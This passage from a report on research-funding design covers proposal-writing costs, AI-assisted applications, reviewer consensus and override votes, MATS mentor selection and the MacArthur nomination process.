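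Each researcher in the model has a project of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write, so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

(v + v₀) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × cost of writing

Here v₀ is the benefit the researcher gets from winning apart from the science, such as promotion or prestige, and k is the share of the writing effort that is recovered as better research, because planning improves a project. Stronger proposals take more work to write, but a good idea reduces that work.

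If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, a winning proposal must be so strong that the best losing applicant would not find it worth matching. The weakest winner therefore has to put in effort worth about as much as the grant. Researchers with better projects get more out of winning and write proposals more easily, so they gain more than they put in. When the funder makes many awards, the best winners keep a good deal of the value because they are much better than the weakest. With few awards, the winners are all about equally good, and nearly everyone puts in effort worth almost as much as the grant.

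The table applies this to Gross and Bergstrom's example, in which projects are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rarer than poor ones. The value of v₀ is 0.25 in the last column and zero in the others.

| Share of researchers funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per award | Research lost if winning also brings prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
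| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, writing proposals uses up 58 percent of the value of the funded research when the funder supports 45 percent of researchers, and 88 percent when it supports 5 percent. When researchers also compete for prestige, the two more selective schemes in the model lose more research to proposal writing than they fund. These numbers do not come from data, so only the direction of the effect should carry over to real funders.

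Real reviewers are inconsistent, and in this model that discourages applicants from overworking their proposals. A researcher near the top gains little from another week of polishing if the panel can't see the difference. This benefit depends on applicants knowing about the inconsistency, because those who believe review is precise will still overwork their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom suggest a partial lottery, which would deliberately reduce the incentive to keep polishing.

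#### An example in hours

A simpler calculation takes the hours per application as given:

cost as a share of the award = (hours per application × value of an hour) / (acceptance rate × size of the award)

Halving the acceptance rate doubles the cost per award, even if each application takes no longer to write. The table assumes 800 applicants, 60 awards and £50 per hour of researcher time. The £450,000 award is the Alignment Project's average. The hours per application are all assumptions, because no funder has published how long its applicants took.

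| Design of the call | Size of award | Applicants' hours per award | Cost per award | Cost as a share of the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours each, then 60 more for the 101 shortlisted | £450,000 | 368 | £18,400 | 4% |
| 80 hours each, in one stage | £450,000 | 1,067 | £53,300 | 12% |
| 20 hours each, in one stage | £10,000 | 267 | £13,300 | 133% |
| 1 hour each, in one stage | £10,000 | 13 | £670 | 7% |

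The time applicants waste looks tolerable when grants are large, but when they are small, the time applicants spend on a form of ordinary length can be worth more than the funder gives away. This is a good argument for BlueDot's 15-minute form.

The 4 percent is far below any figure in the contest model, partly because the model describes competitions that have run long enough for applicants to learn what it takes to win, and the Alignment Project was new. The funding available averaged £33,750 per applicant, equal to 675 hours of work at £50 an hour, so applicants could put in much more effort if the call became a regular one.

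For the same reason, shorter forms may not save applicants much work. Gross and Bergstrom describe an Australian health funder that halved the length of its application in 2014, after which researchers spent more time on it. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) moved to a two-stage process in 2012, partly to save applicants work, and abandoned it after the total workload had barely changed. These are two anecdotes, and other things may have changed in the same years. But they fit the model, in which the prize and the number of awards determine how hard people work, regardless of the application format.

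### Who can actually use an open call

Eligibility rules are the easiest part of a call's openness to check, but the least useful for predicting who gets in. An eligible person still has to hear of the call, write in the style that reviewers expect, and find time to apply before the deadline.

The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions, which shows that news of it travelled widely among organisations but not that it reached people outside them. A funder could easily learn more about this by asking all applicants where they heard of the call. If nearly everyone names a colleague or an alignment forum, the call is reaching people through the same networks as a nomination scheme, though its reliance on them is less visible.

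Style is a barrier in other fields too. *Reforming competitive global public health funding* argues that small and new organisations have to invest heavily to understand what funders expect, and that in many countries writing in English adds to the burden. It also describes calls that look open but in practice favour organisations the funder already supports, which discourages others from applying. The paper is about organisations, but lone researchers have even less help.

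Open calls can also exclude people who have little time to apply. A land surveyor with five free hours a week needs four weeks to complete a 20-hour form, so she can't apply to a call that closes after three, even if she is eligible. A professor can pass the budget to a university grants office. Funders can avoid this problem by taking applications all year, although they must then compare proposals that arrive months apart.

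An open call lets outsiders apply, but there is little evidence that it reaches them. The tiny, unchanging share of MATS applicants without a college education suggests that it does not.

### Gaming

The mildest form of gaming is describing a project in terms of the funder's stated interests without changing the project itself. OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization (whether weak supervisors can control stronger models), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight among the topics it wanted. A researcher with other plans could easily describe them in those words. Changing the project to fit the list isn't gaming, since one purpose of a list is to make people change direction.

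Applicants can also use the cruder tactic of submitting many applications. NIH (2025) reports evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Because review is noisy, even a hasty application has some chance of success. If that chance is 2 percent and each decision is independent, submitting 40 applications raises the chance of at least one grant to 55 percent. Real decisions about one person's applications are not independent, so the true gain is smaller, but almost all the burden of reading the applications falls on others.

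*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (2011) describes a version of this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that each scientist does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, although all of them would save time and keep roughly the same chances if everyone submitted fewer. The weeks it took to write a proposal used to limit the number submitted, but language models have removed much of that limit.

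#### What AI-written proposals look like

The best evidence on AI-written proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* by Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026). They studied about 1,600 confidential applications to NSF and 4,100 to NIH from two large US research universities, including unsuccessful ones, along with the public abstracts of some 131,000 awards from the two agencies. To estimate how much of an abstract a language model had modified, they compared the abstract's vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and AI-rewritten versions of them.

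Qian and colleagues then measured how far each abstract's content was from what the same agency had funded the year before. The same researcher's projects were closer to recent awards when the researcher relied more on AI. NSF awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 places out of 100 lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, and NIH awards about 4 places lower. The measure seems to reflect the projects themselves rather than AI making everyone's prose alike, because distinctiveness hardly changed when they had a model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science.

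At NIH, the same difference in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5 percent more publications from funded projects, but no clear increase in highly cited papers. At NSF, there was no detectable difference in either funding or publications. These results don't show that AI caused the change. Researchers may use it mainly for their safer projects, which would produce the same pattern. If AI is the cause, however, it adds to consensus filtering before review begins, because the unusual versions of projects are never submitted.

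### The surge in applications

Applications to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Postdoctoral Fellowships, which the EU awards to researchers with a doctorate, rose from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The success rate fell from 16.4 to 9.6 percent, and proposals scoring as high as 97 out of 100 went unfunded, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. At that level, the difference in score between funded and unfunded proposals is almost certainly smaller than the disagreement between reviewers.

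The number of applications rose again in September 2026, to 21,627, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). The planned budget would have funded about 1,600 of them, or 7.4 percent. That is 13 or 14 applications for each award, up from 6 two years earlier.

Other explanations for the rise in applications are at least as plausible as AI-written text. The Commission attributes the 2025 rise to applicants based outside the EU, who made up about half the total. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* suggests that the likely cause was the EU's recruitment drive in response to US cuts in science funding and a crackdown on immigration, though nobody can be sure. The European Research Council's Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, drew 7,710 applications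 in October 2026, up 60.4 percent in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). But the council had widened eligibility from 2–7 years after the doctorate to 0–10 years, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026).

Funders have responded in different ways. The EU found more money. In *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026), the European Commission promises support for more than 700 additional researchers over two years and two programmes. Even if 700 extra places all went to the 2026 fellowships, the success rate would reach only about 11 percent.

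Since late September 2025, NIH has instead accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It also refuses applications if AI substantially developed all or part of them. If it detects this after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold money or end the grant. Reviewers may not use AI for their critiques either (NIH, *Apply Responsibly*, 2025).

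CRANE, a British network that supports cybersecurity research with money from the funding body UK Research and Innovation, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a call before any human had read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported. Ten days later, CRANE had agreed to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

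### What the remedies cost unconventional applicants

Caps on applications per person hardly affect applicants like Ruta, who has one idea and will send one application. Limiting people who send forty leaves reviewers more time to read hers. But NIH says that relatively few investigators exceed its cap of six a year, so the cap stops an abuse without reducing the total much. A cap per person also can't help when the surge comes from more people applying once each.

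AI screening is riskier. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's scores, averaged over ten attempts, correlated at 0.26 with the original reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the model's bottom half would discard nearly a third of the applications that reviewers placed in their top tenth. Rejecting only its bottom tenth would discard about 4 percent of them.

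Agreement between two of the original reviewers was only 0.24, so the model's 0.19 agreement with a single reviewer falls short of a low standard. Yusuf's best model, Gemma 3 27B, is small by current standards, and a stronger one might do better. But a model that agrees with reviewers on average can still be consistently wrong about unfamiliar work, and it will repeat the same mistake on every application, whereas human readers' mistakes differ. A funder should therefore have people read a random sample of the rejections, even if it uses a model only to remove the clearest failures, as MATS did.

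A short first-stage application helps people with little time, even if serious competitors spend the hours they save on polishing. But a page of text contains little evidence, and a language model can write a good page about a poor idea. Reviewers who can't tell two short proposals apart will probably look at the applicants' institutions and publications. A short form should therefore require something specific, such as the result of a small experiment or the observation that would make the applicant give up the idea.

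Work tests let an unknown person show skill directly, and MATS uses them for that reason. But they take hours that people with jobs and children may not have, and an unsupervised test may measure the applicant's AI tools rather than their own skill. Paying candidates for their time partly solves the first problem. Supervising the test reduces the second, but candidates must then take it at a set time.

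Interviews make it harder for applicants to rely on text they didn't write. Twenty minutes with each of 800 applicants would take about 270 hours, or seven weeks of one person's work, which is not much for a scheme that gives away £27 million. Finding interviewers who understand the proposals is harder. Interviewers may also mistake fluent English and an academic manner for ability, so they should ask every candidate to explain a particular choice in their plan instead of judging by general impression.

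#### Does AI help outsiders?

A ban on AI-written proposals also takes away help from applicants who have little other support. With AI, someone who has never seen a successful application, or who thinks in another language, can now write a proposal that looks professional. Well-connected applicants have always had colleagues and a grants office to help with this. NIH accepts that AI can reduce the burden of preparing an application, and Qian and colleagues note that it may lower barriers to entry. NSF is less strict than NIH. It encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI and holds researchers responsible for what they submit.

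This argument holds for the writing, but whether outsiders win more grants depends on how reviewers respond. Once everybody writes well, reviewers can't use writing to tell applicants apart, and they may give more weight to references and earlier results, which Ruta lacks. Applicants also save no time in the contest model. If AI halves the time needed for every level of polish, competitors add polish until they are spending as much time as before. And if AI makes a strong proposal as easy to write for a poor idea as for a good one, the competition takes more effort to sort good ideas from poor ones. In the example with perfect reviewers and no prestige, this would raise the share of value lost to writing from 85 to 92 percent at the Alignment Project's acceptance rate of 7.5 percent.

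Qian and colleagues' data can't settle the matter, because they cover only researchers at two large universities and compare each one only with himself or herself. A funder could settle it by offering the same writing help to a random half of first-time applicants and not telling reviewers who received it. Until then, a rule that permits AI editing but requires applicants to defend the idea in person seems fairer to outsiders than NIH's ban. Reviewers could usually tell from a short conversation whether a newcomer had used AI to correct their English or to come up with the idea.

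## Panels, unusual ideas and single-reviewer overrides

An unusual proposal that survives the first reading of an open call usually goes to several reviewers, and the funder averages their scores. Consensus filtering can happen here even if every reviewer is careful and honest. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 10, and the funder has money for only one. The first is another experiment with an established method, and the second is Ruta's loop check.

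| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established method | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Ruta's loop check | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6.50 |

The established method wins by a quarter of a point, although nobody was excited about it and one reviewer gave Ruta the highest possible score.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how reliable Reviewer 1 is compared with the others. If the four reviewers are equally reliable and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average captures all the information about quality in the scores. The 10 is then probably an overestimate, and the funder is right to discount it. But Reviewer 1 may be the only one who understands the idea. If that reviewer's errors have a quarter of the variance of each of the others', the best estimate gives their score four times the weight. Ruta's plan then scores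 8.0 and the established method 6.9.

Reviewers may also disagree because the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose the established project has an expected quality of about 6.75, with a standard deviation of 1, and Ruta's has an expected quality of about 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2. The established project then has about a 1 percent chance of reaching 9 or better, while hers has about an 11 percent chance. A funder that mainly wants a few exceptional results should therefore choose Ruta's proposal, despite its lower average.

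Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that science funders are conservative partly because they typically take a simple average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. This explanation is right only if novel proposals divide reviewers more than ordinary ones do. If all the reviewers dislike a new idea, the panel will reject it however their scores are combined.

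### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

The best experiment on this took place inside a grant competition at a US medical school. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals and never met to discuss them. To measure novelty, the team had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

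The most novel fifth of the proposals got clearly lower scores. Among the less novel ones, scores rose a little with novelty, so reviewers seem to like a small departure from existing work and dislike a large one. Reviewers couldn't see applicants' names, so prejudice against unknown applicants can't explain this.

However, the experiment randomised only who read each proposal, so it does not show why novel proposals differ from the rest. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' publications and citations, the topic and the length of the text, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average. They had the data for these adjustments for only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. The adjusted result for the most novel fifth may therefore depend on about ten proposals.

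The random assignment gives firmer evidence about expertise. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, and the closest reviewers scored about one point out of ten below the most distant. Wang cites the study as evidence of the opposite, a penalty on distant work. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. If so, Ruta's one enthusiast is less likely to be the panel's expert and may be the reviewer who knows least about what could go wrong.

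Real funding decisions offer some evidence on risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), whom Wang cites, found that NIH reviewers appear to penalise researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. This could be conservatism, but researchers whose first project went badly have more reason to change direction. Those who change direction also have less past work relevant to the new project, which a panel could fairly count against them. Wang also cites Guthrie and colleagues' (2018) review of 105 studies, which concluded that bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant review.

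#### When reviewers see each other's scores

Discussion can hurt a disputed proposal's chances. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. Evaluators were shown other people's scores, which were randomly assigned to be higher or lower than their own. They lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

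The example above shows why this hurts unusual ideas. Suppose each reviewer moves halfway towards the average of the other three if that average is below their own score, but only a quarter of the way if it is above (both fractions are invented). Ruta's average falls from 6.50 to 6.21 and the established method's from 6.75 to 6.69, so the gap between them nearly doubles. If reviewers moved by the same fraction in both directions, neither average would change.

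Lane and colleagues' result applies to any disputed proposal, novel or not, and it doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong to change their scores. A critic who has found a fatal flaw deserves more weight than an admirer, and flaws may be easier to confirm than promise. Still, a funder that wants to know who supported a proposal should record each reviewer's score before reviewers see each other's.

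#### Does novel work divide reviewers?

Journal reviewers apparently disagree about as much over the most novel manuscripts as over the least novel. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found this in *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together.

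Overall, journals also accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32 percent. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors favoured the most novel fifth by 18 points in their final decisions, even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists reject whatever is unfamiliar.

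The finding on disagreement is weaker than it looks, though. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted every recommendation except outright rejection as positive, so one reviewer who loved a paper and two who wanted major revisions would count as in full agreement, even though this is the pattern that matters for consensus filtering. They also lacked data on about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected.

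More importantly, a journal reviewer can see the results. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom, separate from their model of contests, in which this difference alone changes what reviewers select. A surprising idea is by definition one that most experts doubt. A finished paper can overcome that doubt with evidence, but a proposal has only a plan. The same unbiased reviewers could therefore favour surprising papers and turn down surprising proposals.

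Some direct evidence suggests that risk divides grant reviewers. Wang reports that Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked 605 experienced reviewers to score mock review statements, and that scores varied more for statements describing higher risk. Mock statements are a poor substitute for real proposals, but this is stronger evidence for Carson and colleagues' argument than the journal data are against it.

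### How a golden ticket works

A golden ticket gives one reviewer a limited right to fund or advance a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used one in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017 and calls it a decisive vote. Each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round. The technology directorate of the US National Science Foundation described a similar scheme in 2023, and the agency proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027.

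Reviewers would have many proposals to use their tickets on. Wang looked at individual votes on 239 unfunded proposals from one Swiss National Science Foundation call and found that 53 of them, or 22 percent, had at least one vote above the funding line.

A ticket is informative because each reviewer gets only one. A reviewer can give 10 out of 10 to any number of proposals, but using the ticket on one means giving up the chance to rescue another. In the *TASTE* study of safety proposals, other researchers agreed much more often with judgements that someone still held with strong confidence after a discussion. Although this shows agreement rather than accuracy, it is a reason to think that a reviewer's conviction contains information that an ordinary score leaves out.

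A ticket helps an idea only if someone on the panel would champion it. If one in twenty qualified reviewers would champion Ruta's loop check, a panel of four has a 19 percent chance of including one, and a panel of twelve has a 46 percent chance. Tickets therefore work best when many people with different views review each proposal, though this takes a lot of reviewer time. Four specialists from the same subfield could use all four of their tickets on the same kind of work.

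Tickets also make favouritism easier. A reviewer who dishonestly raises a friend's score from 5 to 10 adds 1.25 points to a four-person average, which may not be enough to get the friend funded. With a ticket, that reviewer can fund the friend directly. Hiding applicants' names helps less in alignment than in medicine, because the field is small and reviewers often recognise the work. A funder can limit the harm by barring reviewers from using tickets on collaborators and by publishing each ticket holder's name and reasons, as Manifund does with its regrantors.

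Nobody has shown that tickets fund better research. In the published study of the Villum scheme, Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to find out how grantees perceived risk. They did not compare the grantees' results with those another selection rule would have produced. According to Wang, the National Science Foundation's proposal does not include an evaluation of outcomes either.

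### A test on rejected papers

Wang's study of 10,625 rejected conference papers comes closest to a test, because it also compared ways of choosing which extra papers to accept. The main comparison adds places equal to 10 percent of the papers accepted each year.

Wang tested rules for choosing among rejected papers, comparing each with a lottery among all of them. One rule took the papers with the highest average scores. Another took those with the most lopsided support, measured as the gap between the two highest scores after adjusting for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. The outcome was a paper's citation percentile, its rank by citations over two years among submissions from the same year.

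| How the extra papers are chosen | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Most lopsided support from one reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing by reviewers' average beat choosing by a single reviewer's support by 7.75 percentile points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Choosing by a single reviewer's support did about as well as a lottery. Wang treated differences within five points as practically equivalent, but set that margin after seeing preliminary results. Single-reviewer support and the lottery met this standard with 10 percent extra places but not with 5 percent.

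The gap of 7.75 points is a harsh measure of the golden ticket. Wang's adjustment removes the part of lone support that correlates with the panel's average, so a paper with scores of 7, 3, 3 and 3 can rank about as high as one with 10, 6, 6 and 6. If averages predict citations and lopsidedness adds nothing, lone support adjusted this way should do about as well as a lottery, which it did. The gap then mainly measures the average's advantage over a lottery. A reviewer with a real ticket would be unlikely to use it on a paper they had scored 7 when they had given another a 10. Picking papers by their highest single score is probably closer to what reviewers would do, and that rule did only about one point worse than the average.

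A more direct comparison matches papers with the same average score, number of reviewers and year. In each pair, one paper had a supporter, meaning at least one reviewer whose score reached the estimated bar for acceptance, and the other had none. Across 698 pairs with known citations, the papers with a supporter ranked 0.17 percentile points higher, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. If a lone supporter had special insight, these papers should have done noticeably better. Supporters were also very common, since 62 percent of all the rejected papers had at least one.

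Choosing the papers with the most disagreement in either direction beat lone support by about three points, possibly because it also finds good papers that a single hostile reviewer marked down. But it did worse than the average, so Wang's data don't support selecting for disagreement.

#### How far this counts against golden tickets

Wang studied finished papers, whereas a grant reviewer sees only a plan. A lone supporter of a plan may know from experience that a method will work, which the rest of the panel can't check. This advantage is smaller with a finished paper, because everyone can read the results. The conference data also can't show whether reviewers would use a scarce override vote well, since none of them had one. Some of the scores may have been given after the discussion, in which case Wang's lone supporters include people whom the others had failed to persuade.

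Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too. Researchers cite work in popular areas more, and a panel's average score partly reflects popularity, so scores and citations may correlate for reasons unrelated to quality. Two years is also a short time for an unfashionable idea to gain readers.

The biggest gap in Wang's evidence is about exceptional work, which is the usual reason for wanting golden tickets. Suppose that choosing papers only one reviewer supported doubled the share that ended up in the top 1 percent by citations, from 1 to 2 percent. The average percentile would rise by only about half a point, well within Wang's margin of error. A funder would be very happy with that improvement in a field where a few results account for most of the value, but this test would probably miss it.

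The pattern held under three assumptions about the rejected papers whose citations Wang couldn't trace, but without any assumption, the range of possible results is too wide to tell whether it holds.

Even so, a funder with money for a few more grants has better evidence for going further down its ranking than for giving individual reviewers tickets to override it. Tickets are worth trying if the funder cares mainly about rare successes, keeps the scores, and tracks how the reviewers' picks turn out.

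### Research themes in alignment fellowships

If panels filter out unusual ideas, alignment research should cluster around a few themes. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg labelled the publicly listed projects and mentor streams of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. Garg sees each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

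Counting what is on offer can't show why a theme is common. Selectors may have turned away the alternatives, they may have rightly judged the theme more useful, or most of the people willing to mentor may already work on it. The result also depends on what is counted. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a "megastream" whose coalition of mentors covers AI control (keeping a model safe even if it is working against its users), scalable oversight, model internals, security and more. A count of streams would give it the same weight as a stream with one mentor and one subject.

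#### How MATS chooses mentors

Figures on who applied are more useful, and MATS published them for its winter 2024–25 programme. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors. They wanted 223 fellows (then called scholars) in total, but MATS had room for about 80. To choose among the mentors, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers came from non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and some did both. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them.

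Most advisers rated only applicants close to their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the typical applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It then accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its choice of advisers was still biased. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them.

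This partly remedies consensus filtering. A mentor with Ruta's scores of 10, 6, 5 and 5 would average 6.5, so MATS could choose them for variety. A mentor with 10, 3, 3 and 3 would average 4.75 and normally fail, however strongly the first adviser felt. MATS also took into account how confident advisers said they were, which helps if the three sceptics admit that they don't know the area.

MATS accepted one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field, and an unknown applicant would presumably have had to wait for the next round.

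The table shows the results by track, with acceptance rates calculated from MATS's figures.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (including agent foundations and cooperative AI) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

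Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate, which suggests the advisers didn't simply favour the most popular subject. Selection didn't make the mentors more varied overall, though, because oversight and control made up 29 percent of them, about the same as interpretability's share of applicants. Interpretability mentors then took more fellows each, so the subject had 18 percent of mentors but 23 percent of fellows. All this could also be luck, since differences at least this large would arise about one time in four if every track had the same underlying acceptance rate.

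Interpretability's low acceptance rate doesn't seem to come from specialists being harsher on their own field, as they were in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment. Control and red-teaming had just as many advisers, and oversight and control had the highest acceptance rate.

#### Filtering, judgement or supply

The advisers may have been right about interpretability. A year later, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from its ambition to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, the post's first author, had been one of MATS's advisers. This change suggests that the earlier popularity of interpretability reflected a reasonable bet, later revised, more than settled knowledge. But the team changed its approach without abandoning interpretability,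 so the change doesn't show that MATS should have picked fewer interpretability mentors, or more.

Supply clearly matters, since interpretability already made up 28 percent of the applicants before any adviser had rated anyone. Mentors wanted nearly three times as many fellows as MATS could take, so it was not short of mentors in general, but it could only choose from the subjects they offered. Supply may also lag behind the field's needs. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. Today's mentors may therefore reflect what funders and researchers cared about some time ago.

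A fellowship can counteract this by reserving places for work that would otherwise lose out to the subjects its usual mentors favor. MATS now has a separate theory track for agent foundations, mathematical work on interpretability and similar subjects, because it thinks experiments on current models won't settle some of the hardest questions. A separate track protects a subject from competition with more popular ones, but it does less for an unusual idea within that subject, because the mentors who choose the fellows may all find the idea strange.

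At the mentor stage, the applicants were already about as concentrated on a few themes as the accepted mentors. This suggests that the concentration came more from who applied than from who was selected, but it doesn't rule out an effect of selection. MATS reports average cutoffs and totals by track, neither of which shows when one adviser loved a candidate and three rejected them. MATS at first kept the advisers' identities private so that they would rate honestly, then named ten of the twelve after a commenter objected that outsiders could not check the process. The names help outsiders judge whether the advisers think alike, but outsiders would need the individual ratings, with the candidates' names removed, to see how often an adviser was overruled.

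## Nomination by invited experts

Under nomination, experts suggest the candidates, whereas MATS could choose its mentors only from the people who applied. The best-known example is the MacArthur Fellowship, which does not accept applications. The MacArthur Foundation, a US charity, has awarded it since 1981 to people in any field.

### How the MacArthur Fellowship works

The MacArthur Foundation invites new nominators throughout the year, and each serves for several months. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says it finds them through board members, selectors, past nominators and other experts. In 2012 it had hundreds of nominators, according to its *2012 MacArthur Fellows*. A nominator writes a page or two about what the nominee has done and what the award would make possible, and suggests other people who could give an independent opinion. Nominators may nominate as many people as they like.

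Staff reject the nominations that look implausible or badly timed and investigate the rest. For the most promising, they collect letters from experts in the nominee's field and file these with samples of the nominee's work. A committee of about twelve people from the arts, sciences, business and public service reads the files. It can ask for more investigation, defer a nominee until new work appears, or drop the nominee. The board approves the final list. The process takes at least nine months and sometimes several years.

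About 2,000 nominations a year lead to 20 to 30 fellowships, or roughly one for every 80 nominations. A nominee's odds may be better than that, because several people can nominate the same person and the foundation never completely rules anyone out. Each fellow receives $800,000 over five years, with no conditions on how to spend it.

Consensus filtering can still happen after nomination. One nominator can put a person in the running, but a committee decides, relying on letters from the nominee's own field. In *Reflections and Results from Our Fellows Strategy Review*, Marlies Carruth, who directs the programme, describes every award as an endorsement by the recipient's peers and presents this as a strength. It is a disadvantage, however, for someone whose peers think the work is misguided. Keeping old nominees in consideration helps a little, since by the next review the evidence may have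 improved and some selectors will have been replaced.

### What secrecy is for

The foundation keeps the names of nominators, outside experts and selectors secret. It says people are franker when they know only staff and the committee will read their opinions. This is plausible, especially for criticism of a colleague. But secrecy also protects a rival who writes an unfair letter, and the nominee never gets to reply.

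Secrecy also protects nominators from lobbying, because candidates can't easily court them without knowing who they are. *MacArthur Fellows*, the MacArthur Foundation's current description of the programme, gives independence from outside influence as a reason for the secrecy.

The foundation also asks nominators and outside experts not to tell nominees they are being considered, so nominees write no proposals and waste no time if they aren't chosen. In Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, this would prevent most of the loss of research caused by writing applications. Some of the work moves to other people, though. If a letter takes two hours, 2,000 letters take 160 hours per fellowship, not counting the time of staff and outside experts. If an open call drew 2,000 applications of 20 hours each, applicants would spend 1,600 hours per award. These hours are guesses, but the open call would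 probably still take more time even if they were considerably wrong.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the nominators all come from the same few circles. When the foundation interviewed board members, selectors and staff for a 2012 review, a notable share thought the selection process lacked transparency.

### What is known about results

That review, summarised in the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program*, is the foundation's most detailed public account of how fellows fare. Of the 704 fellows surveyed, 300 replied. Among them, 93 percent reported better financial stability and 88 percent reported more opportunity to express their creativity. The second figure could be anywhere from 38 to 95 percent for all 704, depending on how the other 404 would have answered. Fellows also can't know what they would have done without the award, so their answers would be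 weak evidence of its effect even if everyone had replied honestly.

The review did not catalogue fellows' later achievements, on the grounds that no suitable comparison group exists. But the foundation's own files contain a fairly good one, the nominees who reached the committee's final meeting and were not selected. Most of them never knew they were candidates, so rejection can't have discouraged them, as it might in an open call. Some would win in a later year, which complicates the comparison but doesn't make it useless.

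The main independent evidence comes from *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023). It compared papers by 119 scientists who became MacArthur Fellows between 2004 and 2013, using papers from the three years up to and including the award and from the second to fourth years after it. Both sets of papers had the same length of time to collect citations.

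| Outcome | Median change after the award | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | −2 | 0.857 |
| Number of papers | +1 | 0.001 |
| Citations per paper | −3.3 | 0.005 |

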